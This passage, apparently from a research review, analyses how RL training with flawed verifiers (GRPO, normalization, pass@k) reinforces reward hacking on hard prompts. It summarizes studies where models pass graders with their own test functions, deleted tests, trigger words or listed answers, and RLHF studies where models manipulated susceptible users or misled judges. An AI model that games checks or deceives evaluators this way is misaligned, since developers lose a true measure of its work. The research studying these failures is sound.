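where V is the current expected reward. V never falls under exact gradient ascent. An output that scores below the starting value of V therefore generally does not gain probability, and Shang and colleagues call reward errors on such outputs benign. An exception can arise when outputs share features, because a bad output that resembles well-rewarded ones may rise along with them.

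On hard prompts, the baseline V starts low, so more reward errors exceed it. If quality cannot improve much, V also stays low. Suppose honest attempts average 0.3 at best and the model cannot predict which will succeed. An exploit that scores 0.5 then keeps a positive advantage however common it becomes, because any mixture of 0.3 and 0.5 averages less than 0.5. The hypothesis about maximizing the same graded reward on every prompt therefore fits this case better than the normal-error example, where error was added to quality and did not compete with it.

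An exploit that earns the full reward of 1 never has a negative advantage. Its advantage is 0.1 on inputs where the expected reward is 0.9, and 0.95 on inputs where the expected reward is 0.05. But a positive advantage doesn't guarantee that the exploit's share of accepted responses will grow. The rate of change of a response's logit includes a factor of π(y), the response's current probability, so common responses gain faster than rare ones with the same reward.

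In the earlier three-prompt example, the exploit starts at 1% on every prompt, while honest success starts at 30% on the easy prompt and 0.1% on the middle one. We can treat honest success, the exploit and failure as three outputs with separate logits, and follow the equation without a KL penalty until the pass rate reaches 95%. The hack share then falls from 3.2% to 0.5% on the easy prompt and rises from 91% to 99.7% on the middle one. The optimal-policy formula left both shares unchanged, so training dynamics can widen the gap in hack share between easy and hard prompts.

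Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition for the hack share to grow. It adds two terms. The first, "hack bias", is proportional to the current hack share. The second, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses, and can be negative. With three separate outputs, the condition reduces to a hack share above one half, which is typical of a prompt where honest success is rarer than the exploit. A real model can write many different correct programs, with many features in common, so its threshold could be higher or lower.

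Very improbable exploits have little effect early in training. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy is wrong only about outputs whose starting probability is below a threshold, training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce nearly the same policy up to a chosen time. The threshold shrinks exponentially as that time grows, so the guarantee is useful mainly for short runs. At the optimum, by contrast, even a very rare exploit receives the full multiplier of exp(1/β).

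Partial credit can also keep a model from finding a good response even when one exists. Shang and colleagues prove that if an output with a mediocre reward is initially much more likely than the best output, it can absorb almost all the probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving 0.5 for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

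An all-or-nothing pass mark has one advantage on hard prompts. It gives no reward to exploits that would otherwise earn partial credit, though it still rewards exploits that pass completely.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Differences in input difficulty motivated reward normalization before GRPO existed. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang et al., 2022) trained a small network to write prompts for a larger language model. In one task, the larger model had to rewrite sentences in a different style. Some sentences needed only a few changed words, so they earned higher rewards than complex ones. Deng and colleagues argued that using one reward scale for all inputs could bias and destabilize training. They converted each reward to a z-score, as GRPO later did, by subtracting the mean reward for that input and dividing by the standard deviation.

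A z-score keeps inputs with large reward differences from dominating the updates, but it doesn't show whether a high score reflects good work. Deng and colleagues addressed vulnerable rewards as a separate problem by redesigning the reward, for instance with a large bonus for a correct classification.

When rewards are 0 or 1 and k of G responses pass, the division gives each accepted response an advantage of √((G − k)/k). The table shows this advantage for a group of 16, along with the size of the group's whole update, ignoring how much accepted and rejected responses differ.

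| Responses that pass | Advantage of each accepted response: divided, undivided | Size of the group's update: divided, undivided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87, 0.94 | 0.24, 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.73, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.26, 0.06 | 0.24, 0.06 |

A lone accepted response gets almost four times the advantage of an accepted response in an evenly split group. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the ratio is just under two. If the lone accepted response is an exploit, it gets the full increase, because the advantage depends only on the verifier's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies "whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives."

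In the three-prompt example with groups of 16, an exploit that is equally common on every prompt has an average advantage of 1.4 on the easy prompt and 3.7 on the other two, a ratio of 2.6. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, gives it averages of 0.65 and 0.93, a ratio of 1.4. Exploits therefore get extra reinforcement on hard prompts even without the division, and the division increases it.

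In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026), the average update for a prompt with pass rate p points from rejected responses toward accepted ones, with a total weight of p(1 − p) for RLOO and √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. Both weights are largest at a pass rate of 0.5, where a prompt has 5.3 times the weight of one at 0.05 under RLOO and 2.3 times under GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards therefore narrows the gap, but prompts of medium difficulty still have the most weight.

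A hard prompt can therefore produce a small update, nearly all of which favours exploits. On the middle prompt of the example, ten of every eleven accepted responses are exploits, so exploits receive about ten elevenths of the positive part of the update.

Researchers call the relative increase for very easy and very hard prompts a difficulty bias. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that GRPO, with large groups and leaving aside its limits on update size and its KL penalty, maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average pass rate p. This curve is steep near 0 and 1, so raising a pass rate from 1% to 5% counts about three times as much as raising it from 48% to 52%. The division therefore gives more relative weight to very hard and very easy prompts than maximizing the pass rate would.

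Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded pass rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total weight with the division and 13.9% without it. With groups of eight, the difference would be smaller (17.0% against 14.3%) because many groups at the extremes have identical rewards.

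They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable pass rate. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of prompts had an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation included no exploits, and a pass counted as a success. If some passes had been exploits, the division would have sped up learning those too.

In real training, Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation had its clearest effect on easy problems. The model soon gave nearly identical results within each group, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it produced unstable updates. Removing the division helped on these problems but made little difference on hard ones. The experiments measured mathematical accuracy, so they do not show how the division affects exploits.

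### Groups in which every response fails

Under RLOO and GRPO, a group with identical rewards produces no update, so an impossible prompt contributes nothing until the model samples an exploit. Suppose it does this once in 1,000 responses. About 1.6% of groups of 16 then contain an exploit, so one pass through 1,000 impossible prompts yields about 16 such groups. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a lone exploit in a group gets an advantage of 3.87, and the group has no honest success to reinforce alongside it.

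A group is silent when all of its responses pass or all of them fail, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G for pass rate p and group size G. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of Big-Math problems would produce a silent group at a group size of eight. Larger groups are less likely to be silent on hard but solvable problems, but they also make the model more likely to find an exploit on an impossible one.

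DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) discards silent groups and samples more prompts to replace them, so any group from an impossible prompt that remains in the batch must contain an exploit. Discarding the silent groups doesn't change the advantages within that group, but it increases the group's share of the batch. If 44% of groups are silent, each remaining group's share rises by a factor of about 1.8.

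Other methods use a second score when the verifier gives no signal. *VeriGate* (2026) studies process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. In one comparison, a model was trained with the combined step scores as its reward and evaluated on a set of hard prompts. The step scores rose rapidly, while the share of correct final answers stayed nearly flat. *VeriGate* interprets this as exploitation of the process reward model's biases. With its own method, which uses step scores only when the verifier gives no signal, the two measures rose more closely together, but correctness on these prompts remained close to zero. The comparison shows exploitation on hard prompts, but it has no matching set of easy prompts, so it doesn't show whether hard prompts are worse affected.

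### Whether group estimates undervalue hard prompts

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that group-based estimates undervalue correct responses to hard prompts. This seems to conflict with the boost for lone accepted responses.

For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, an accepted response would have an advantage of 0.95 if the baseline were the exact pass rate. But a group of eight that contains an accepted response has a mean reward of at least 1/8, so the estimated advantage is at most 0.875. The estimate is still too low after dividing by the standard deviation, because it is at most 2.65 and the exact pass rate would give 4.36.

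The apparent conflict comes from comparing 2.65 with two different values. GRPO gives the rare success a larger advantage than the 1 that an accepted response gets in an evenly split group, but a smaller one than the 4.36 that its formula would give if the algorithm knew the pass rate.

The undervaluation also occurs only in mixed groups, in which some responses pass and others fail. When all eight responses fail, each gets an advantage of 0 instead of −0.05, which is an error in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues note that, before normalization, the errors cancel exactly when averaged over all groups. The summary in Gupta and Joshi's survey leaves out this condition.

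Yang and colleagues propose giving hard prompts more weight and easy prompts less, and report higher accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Their analysis treats any response with a reward of 1 as correct. If a verifier accepts an exploit, group estimates therefore undervalue it as much as a legitimate solution, and the reweighting strengthens it by the same factor. Their experiments do not show whether exploitation increases as a result.

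### Training for success in several attempts

The pass@k objective shifts weight toward hard prompts more strongly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that its gradient on a prompt with pass rate p equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 4, the multiplier is 3.4 at p = 0.05, 0.5 at p = 0.5, and 0.004 at p = 0.9.

Matrenok and colleagues use the equivalence between pass@k and a prompt-dependent β to build a training method. Before training, they sample responses from the starting model to estimate its pass rate on each prompt. From this they calculate the pass rate at the optimum, and from that the β for the prompt. Ordinary algorithms can then train for pass@k, in some cases with only one new response per prompt.

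The estimated pass rates count exploits as successes, so a developer who wants the model to explore difficult but solvable problems will also push it to explore ways of passing impossible ones.

Pass@k accelerates exploits while they are rare but restrains them once they are common. In the three-prompt example with k = 4, the multiplier starts at 3.9 on the impossible prompt and 1.3 on the easy one, so the exploit gets a larger early boost where no honest solution exists. As the exploit spreads, the pass rate rises and the multiplier shrinks. At the optimum, exploits make up 39% of responses to the impossible prompt, compared with 50% under ordinary training at the same β.

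It restrains honest success in the same way, lowering the pass rate on the easy prompt from 98% to 60%. Matrenok and colleagues found a similar trade-off in mathematics and coding, where models trained with k above 1 typically gained less on a single attempt but more over many attempts. Those experiments measured successful answers and passed tests, so they did not test the predictions about exploits, which remain derivations.

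### Training runs with a working exploit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, provide the most direct evidence on how advantages affect exploits in a real model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with GRPO, including division by the standard deviation. The grader let a response supply its own testing function, so a wrong program could pass if the response included a function that accepted it. These hacks made up 24% of responses at the start and about 53% after 40 more steps of ordinary training.

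Li and colleagues then added a stronger verifier that could check about a third of the accepted responses. A caught hack received a reward of −2.5, compared with 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for an ordinary failure. When the verifier checked the groups with the fewest passes first, hacking nearly disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs. When it checked groups in random order, hacking still reached 36–52% of responses by the last ten steps, despite about twice as many checks.

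This fits the prediction that hacks receive the most reinforcement when few other responses pass. But early in training, the targeted checks also found hacks in 55–63% of the accepted responses they covered, compared with 44–46% for random groups, so the experiment does not separate the effect of larger advantages from that of better detection. It also sorted groups by the number of passes, which can be low for reasons other than a low ceiling.

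Li and colleagues also tested whether the advantages that a checking scheme leaves on hacks predict how hacking changes later in training. They averaged those advantages over about 1,000 prompts at the start of each run. The sign of the average correctly predicted whether hacking would persist or disappear in 33 of 39 runs, but its size did not reliably rank the methods.

In runs where a caught hack received only the reward for an ordinary failure, hacking spread, and the share of hacks found in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. The verifier counts a successful exploit as a pass, so the exploit raises the pass rate of any prompt where the model uses it. An exploit may therefore grow fastest on prompts with low pass rates and later be most common on prompts with high ones. An experiment that sorts prompts by pass rates measured late in training could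 miss the connection between hacking and difficulty.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with a flawed verifier and saw its reward rise while correctness fell. This result supports their account of how hacking can grow, but the experiment didn't compare easy and hard prompts.

The effect of dividing by the standard deviation is still untested in such a setting. In a second environment, Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that could pass an arithmetic task by changing the target number. Their targeted checks suppressed hacking with or without the division, and final correctness was 4 to 11 percentage points higher without the division. All of those runs included the checks, so they did not test whether the division increases hacking without them.

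## Small simulations with flawed verifiers

In a small simulation, researchers specify the verifier's errors, so they can count every false positive and change one property of the errors at a time.

The filter result in *Wrong the Same Way* describes the optimum of training, where the hack share on each prompt stays at its starting value. In the same paper, Li and colleagues simulate step-by-step training to study how it departs from this optimum.

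### A wrong answer that some or all prompts accept

The simulation has 64 prompts, each a multiplication of two numbers from 2 to 9. Each prompt has only 100 possible responses, the two-digit strings from 00 to 99, so Li and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of every response after every update. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 100,000 parameters.

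On each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one wrong string, called a leak. The experiment varies how many prompts share the same leak, from each prompt having its own to all 64 sharing one. The false-positive rate stays the same because the verifier always accepts one of the 99 wrong strings on each prompt.

Supervised training first taught the model to multiply correctly 44% of the time and to give each leak occasionally. Its hack fraction (the hack share averaged over prompts) was 0.128. Li and colleagues then ran 400 reinforcement learning updates with each of ten random seeds. The average hack fraction fell to 0.025 when each leak worked on one prompt and rose to 0.160 when a single leak worked on all of them. Accuracy reached 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

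To test whether shared parameters caused the difference, Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the network, so training on one prompt could not affect another. The number of prompts sharing a leak then had almost no effect. Even when all 64 prompts shared one leak, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 95.9%.

### How prompts affect one another

Suppose that on some prompts the verifier accepts the string 37, which is not the product of any of these pairs. The model's average pass rate starts at about 0.475, and for simplicity we use that as the baseline for every prompt.

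When the model answers 37 on a prompt that accepts it, the advantage is 1 − 0.475 = +0.525, and the update makes 37 more likely on that prompt. Because all prompts use the same parameters, the update also makes 37 somewhat more likely on the others. When the model answers 37 on a prompt that rejects it, the advantage is 0 − 0.475 = −0.475, and the update makes 37 less likely on that prompt and somewhat less likely on the others.

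If the model gives 37 equally often on every prompt and all prompts affect one another equally, the pushes add up. With 16 accepting prompts, the total is 16 × 0.525 − 48 × 0.475 = −14.4, so 37 becomes rarer. With all 64 accepting, it is +33.6. In general, the total is positive when the fraction of prompts that accept the answer exceeds the pass rate.

The direction can change because the pass rate rises during training. An answer accepted on 48 prompts starts with a total of +17.6. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9, each prompt where it is accepted contributes only +0.1 and each prompt where it is rejected contributes −0.9, so the total falls to −9.6. Other prompts have little effect on correct answers, because most products differ from prompt to prompt.

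In the full formula, each push also depends on how often the model gives the answer on that prompt. When each prompt had its own leak, the starting model gave a leak with probability 0.033 on the prompt that accepted it and about 0.005 on each of the others, so the prompts that rejected it pushed it down only weakly. Li and colleagues also trained starting models that gave a shared wrong answer about equally often on every prompt. Reinforcement learning then pushed that answer below its starting level whenever some prompts rejected it.

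This mechanism explains only part of how prompts affect one another. It correctly predicted the direction of the exact effect of other prompts in 93% of averages over prompts, but for only 70% of individual prompts. The effects it leaves out were about as large as the ones it includes.

The number of errors a verifier makes can therefore be a poor guide to the damage they do. Li and colleagues built a verifier with both kinds of leak and compared two repairs, each of which removed 64 accepted errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared leak and 90.9% after removing the 64 separate leaks. At a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

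### Seeds and learning rates

The final hack fraction for the shared leak averaged 0.160, but the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. The median was 0.11, slightly below the starting value, and the fraction rose in five runs and fell in the other five. At this learning rate, the experiment shows clearly that separate leaks shrink, but not that a shared leak grows.

The learning rate strongly affects the hack fraction. The table gives the average change in this fraction from its starting value under Adam, a standard method for computing updates.

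| Learning rate | Each leak works on one prompt | One leak works on all 64 | Runs in which the shared leak's hack fraction rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 |

Li and colleagues based their main result on the smallest learning rate that brought the verifier's reward close to its best value, a choice that favours cautious training. At three times that rate, most of the accepted answers to the shared-leak prompts were wrong, but the verifier's reward was just as high, so a developer watching only the reward could not have told these runs apart.

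GRPO with groups of eight and group normalization gave −0.103 for separate leaks and +0.663 for a shared one. Across the optimizers and learning rates that Li and colleagues tried, hacking increased with sharing in 10 of 11 settings, and training broke down in the other. The comparison between shared and separate leaks is therefore reliable, but whether hacking ends above its starting level with either kind of leak depends on how the developer trains.

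A KL penalty moved the results back toward the filter prediction. With separate leaks, a coefficient of 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its starting value. This prevented the helpful decline in hacking and so lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Whether the hacking settled on hard prompts

Li and colleagues built a range of difficulty into the starting model by targeting honest success rates spaced evenly from about 1% to 87%, which they assigned to prompts independently of the leaks. They don't break down the final hacking by difficulty, but their training recipe and summary figures allow a partial reconstruction.

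On the hardest prompt, the recipe gives the correct answer a probability of about 1% and the leak about 4%, for a hack share of 80%. On the easiest prompt, the probabilities are 87% and 3%, for a hack share of 3%. The leak starts out more likely than the correct answer on only the three hardest prompts.

After training with separate leaks, the leak was more likely than the correct answer on about one of the 64 prompts (2%). When all prompts shared a leak, this was true of about ten (16%). These percentages are close to the final hack fractions of 0.025 and 0.160, which suggests that hacking became nearly total on a few prompts and nearly vanished on the rest. With a shared leak, the correct answer must have started out more likely than the leak on at least seven of the ten prompts, on average. Those seven may well have been the next hardest, but the paper does not identify them. Li and colleagues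 stored the final probabilities for each prompt and released their raw results, so other researchers should be able to check.

Even that check would test the hypothesis only indirectly. Every prompt has a correct answer, and training with separate leaks reached 97.4% accuracy, so the attainable quality was high on almost every prompt. The prompts differed in how often the model succeeded at the start of training.

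If pass rates stayed different across prompts, the mechanism suggests that hard prompts where the verifier accepts an exploit would do most to spread it, and easy prompts where the verifier rejects it would do most to suppress it. Li and colleagues' appendix gives each prompt's push toward the exploit, with the prompt's own pass rate as the baseline. A hard prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 contributes +0.95 if the verifier accepts the exploit and −0.05 if it rejects it. For an easy prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, the contributions are +0.1 and −0.9.

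Two consequences follow, neither of which Li and colleagues tested. If an exploit works everywhere, a model may learn it on hard prompts and then use it on easy ones too, which would narrow the difference that the hypothesis predicts. If an exploit works only on hard prompts, training on easy ones may discourage it, but only if the model sometimes tries it there. Otherwise, training on easy prompts neither reinforces nor discourages it.

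### Random errors

In *Wrong the Same Way*, the verifier makes errors that a model can learn to trigger. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies random errors instead. Its verifier accepts each correct response with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and each wrong response with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). The difference, J = TPR − FPR, measures how much better the verifier is than guessing.

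On a single prompt, the average reward is the TPR for correct responses and the FPR for wrong ones. If J (TPR minus FPR) is positive, correct responses have the higher average advantage and become more probable, and if J is negative, wrong responses do. As long as J stays positive, noise in this model changes the speed of training but not its final result.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on a 3-billion-parameter language model by randomly flipping the verdicts on about 10,000 Python problems. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training.

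| TPR | FPR | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction well. The second half of the claim, that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy, has less support because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a counterexample in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped labels, even though J was 0.4.

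In this model, a verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, so there is no exploit to learn on easy or hard prompts, and the hypothesis does not apply.

Under the same equations, training only weakly reinforces honest solutions on very hard prompts. With a perfect verifier, accuracy changes about 127 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%. At exactly zero, it never changes because the model produces no correct responses to reinforce.

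### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers whose errors depend on what the model writes. Egashira and colleagues trained two language models to add and subtract a few decimal numbers. Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, started at about 21% accuracy, and OLMo3, with 7 billion, started at about 16%. The table gives the accuracy of single attempts after training with different verifiers.

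| Verifier's error | Qwen3 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
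| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage, and so did systematic rejections, which the models learned to avoid. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic acceptances were much more harmful, and the damage depended on the behaviour that came with whatever triggered acceptance. When a model learned to begin with "Certainly", its arithmetic was still mostly sound, but a model that learned to write "python" produced code instead of a calculation and then gave an arbitrary number.

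To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the responses that contain it, with advantage computed from true correctness. A negative value means that these responses are correct less often than the model's other responses. The researchers then did about 60 training runs, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger.

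Rewarding common phrases with a negative conditional advantage made accuracy collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's responses, and rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions until accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and the model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rare, and accuracy stalled at a moderate level.

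The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly correct answers that a verifier accepted, so that it covered only answers above the true value or only answers below it. The new verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training with it produced worse models. The main patterns held across three seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

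All the problems came from one difficulty setting, and models could learn to solve about nine in ten of them honestly. One variation still bears on the hypothesis. When the word "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models did not adopt it, probably because honest arithmetic soon earned an average reward above 0.5. If so, the trick, like the half-credit exploit discussed earlier, would keep its advantage on prompts where honest success cannot reach 50%. Egashira and colleagues did not test this, but they could do so by adding a second, harder group of problems.

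Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies reconciles the two sets of results in the same way. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the accuracy a model reaches in a fixed time. False positives that the model can learn to trigger lead to stalled progress or collapse.

### Tracking hacks against correct answers

Moya and colleagues track how likely hacks are relative to correct responses during training, which the accuracy figures do not show. They use the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of a hack divided by the probability of a correct response. The log odds are zero when the two are equally likely and rise as hacks become relatively more likely.

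For one prompt with separate logits for correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, the log odds change at a rate of

(1 − p) · (p_H − p_G),

where p is the pass rate, p_H is the probability of a hack and p_G is the probability of a correct response. In the earlier three-prompt example, this rate starts at −0.20 on the easy prompt and +0.009 on the middle one. Training thus drives hacks out of the easy prompt more than twenty times as fast as it favours them on the middle one. In a short run, most of the difference between the two prompts would come from the improvement on the easy one.

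Moya and colleagues tested a richer model in which updates on one response could affect similar ones. It had eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, a third of them correct, a third hacks and a third rejected. The starting pass rate was two thirds in every run. When hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses, correctness rose throughout the recorded period. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Correctness can therefore fall even when a clear majority of accepted responses are correct at the start.

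The threshold also depended on the features of the rejected responses. With the starting hack share held at 30%, changing only those features could make the decline start earlier or prevent it. Two prompts with the same pass rate and hack share may therefore develop differently.

Moya and colleagues saw a similar competition in a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace digits according to a set of rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. The model started with 30% correct responses and 30% hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying the hint passed the verifier on every prompt, so training on any prompt never made copying less likely. That fits the mechanism in *Wrong the Same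 Way*, although Moya and colleagues did not vary the number of prompts on which the verifier accepted the hint.

Their results concern averages over prompts, and all eight prompts in the simulation started with the same probabilities of correct responses and hacks. They note that a rise in the average pass rate does not guarantee that the pass rate rises, or that the hack share falls, on every prompt.

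### Applying the conditions to single prompts

Rad and colleagues derive their condition for one prompt but test it with averages and the same error rates on every prompt. Real verifiers can be much better on some prompts than on others. Suppose that on 99 tasks a verifier accepts 95% of correct responses and 1% of wrong ones, so J is 0.94. On the hundredth task the tests contradict each other, and the only good response is to report the contradiction. The verifier rejects every such report and accepts only the 1% of other responses that delete a test. J is −0.01 on that task, but the average over all 100 tasks is still 0.93. A developer who checked only the average would call the verifier excellent, yet the condition predicts that training on the hundredth task will make good responses rarer.

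This is an inference that none of these papers tests. It also understates the problem, because J can be high on a prompt where exploits are gaining share. On the middle prompt of the three-prompt example, honest success starts at 0.1% and the exploit at 1%. A verifier that accepts both and rejects everything else has a J of about 0.99 on that prompt. Yet in the earlier calculation without a KL penalty, the hack share rose from 91% to 99.7%. J is high because it compares correct responses with the average wrong response, and nearly all wrong responses on that prompt are ordinary failures that earn no reward. The log odds instead compare correct responses with the exploit, which starts out ten times as likely.

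J is undefined on a prompt with no correct response, because there is no true-positive rate to measure. Training can still move probability from ordinary failures to an exploit. So the lower the rate of honest success on a prompt, the less useful its J is for judging the risk of exploitation.

### Planted errors and natural ones

In all these simulations, the researchers planted the errors or chose which responses would count as hacks. Li and colleagues also taught their model the leaks before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment does not measure how often a model would discover an exploit on its own. That rate matters most for impossible prompts, where the first accepted response has to be an exploit.

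Prompts also share exploits differently in the multiplication task than in coding tasks. Multiplication prompts share an exploit only if the same two digits work on each. Coding prompts can share a strategy, such as deleting a failing test, even though the code that carries it out differs from task to task. Updates on one task might strengthen the strategy everywhere or only on similar tasks, and nobody has yet measured this in a large model. The simulations also do not compare prompts with high and low ceilings under an equally flawed verifier, which is the central comparison.

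Natural errors in a verifier can behave differently from planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on short Python problems, using either the original tests or a much larger set. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time, but those programs differ by task and look like honest attempts. In the main comparison, the models trained on the two sets of tests differed by only 0.2 percentage points on held-out problems. However, the share of false positives was 43.8 points higher on training tasks that a check before training had marked as leaky than on the other training tasks.

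After Zhang controlled for difficulty, the check predicted which tasks would produce false positives about as well as before, with a rank correlation of 0.79. In this setting, weak tests therefore mattered even among tasks of similar difficulty. The rate of false positives stayed flat in two of the three model families and declined in the third, which is closer to the filter prediction than to the growth Li and colleagues saw with a shared leak. The main runs lasted 400 updates, and the rate did not grow in a continuation to 800 either. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the results do not show whether larger models or much longer training would turn such errors into exploits.

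## Fine-tuning experiments with easier and harder training tasks

The simulations do not show whether language models of a useful size exploit a verifier more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Testing this requires training runs that differ only in task difficulty. Few experiments meet this condition exactly, but several come close.

In the 2024 RLHF study *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chat models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were a small minority, and behaved normally with the rest. Training can therefore confine an exploit to the inputs where it increases reward. But those inputs differed from the rest in having a gullible rater, not in lacking good answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also from 2024,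 Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge answers to difficult questions in limited time. After RLHF, the judges accepted more wrong answers. The answers were hard to check, but that does not mean good answers were hard to produce.

Later experiments replaced the human judges with models, so researchers could follow exploitation throughout training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model marks as met or not met. A separate panel of judges checked each criterion that the trained model newly got credit for. With a weak judge, the share of these credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% without rising, so some exploitation remained but it did not grow.

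### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used a task whose verifier has the same flaw at every level of difficulty. The model reads a description of several trains and their cars, with some trains labelled eastbound and others westbound. It must write a logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

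A simple verifier applies the response to the trains and checks the labels, so it also accepts a response that just lists the eastbound trains by name. To catch such responses, Helff and colleagues applied each response a second time after renaming all the trains and cars but leaving their colours and other properties unchanged. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed one, because a real rule still works after the renaming. Some shortcuts were plain lists, while others looked like rules but named individual cars.

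The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 20 levels of complexity, grouped into four tiers of 250 tasks. Each model answered every task once. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with a real rule, followed by the number of shortcuts.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 77%, 3 | 50%, 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 100%, 0 | 100%, 1 | 74%, 23 | 44%, 59 |
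| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 100%, 0 | 85%, 0 | 26%, 0 | 8%, 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 99%, 0 | 74%, 37 | 12%, 147 | 3%, 184 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 99%, 0 | 68%, 0 | 11%, 0 | 2%, 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 81%, 2 | 60%, 1 | 11%, 3 | 2%, 7 |

Across all models, Helff and colleagues report 40 shortcuts in levels 1–10 and 458 in levels 11–20, though their figures for individual models add up to 41 and 459. GPT-5 Nano produced 368 of them, but the count still rises from 4 to 128 without it. Weaker tests on hard tasks cannot explain the rise, because a list of names passes the simple verifier at every level. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar rise with difficulty in models that had already been trained, when they played games.

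A low success rate was not enough to produce shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B solved only 2% of the hard tasks but never used a shortcut. GPT-5 Mini solved far more hard tasks at high effort than at low effort, yet it used shortcuts only at high effort. A model may need time to think to find an exploit, as well as an incentive to use it.

Training seems to matter too. Models that had not been through RLVR, such as GPT-4o, used no shortcuts at any level, although Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3 produced no shortcuts, but OLMo-3.1, which went through RLVR for longer, produced 13.

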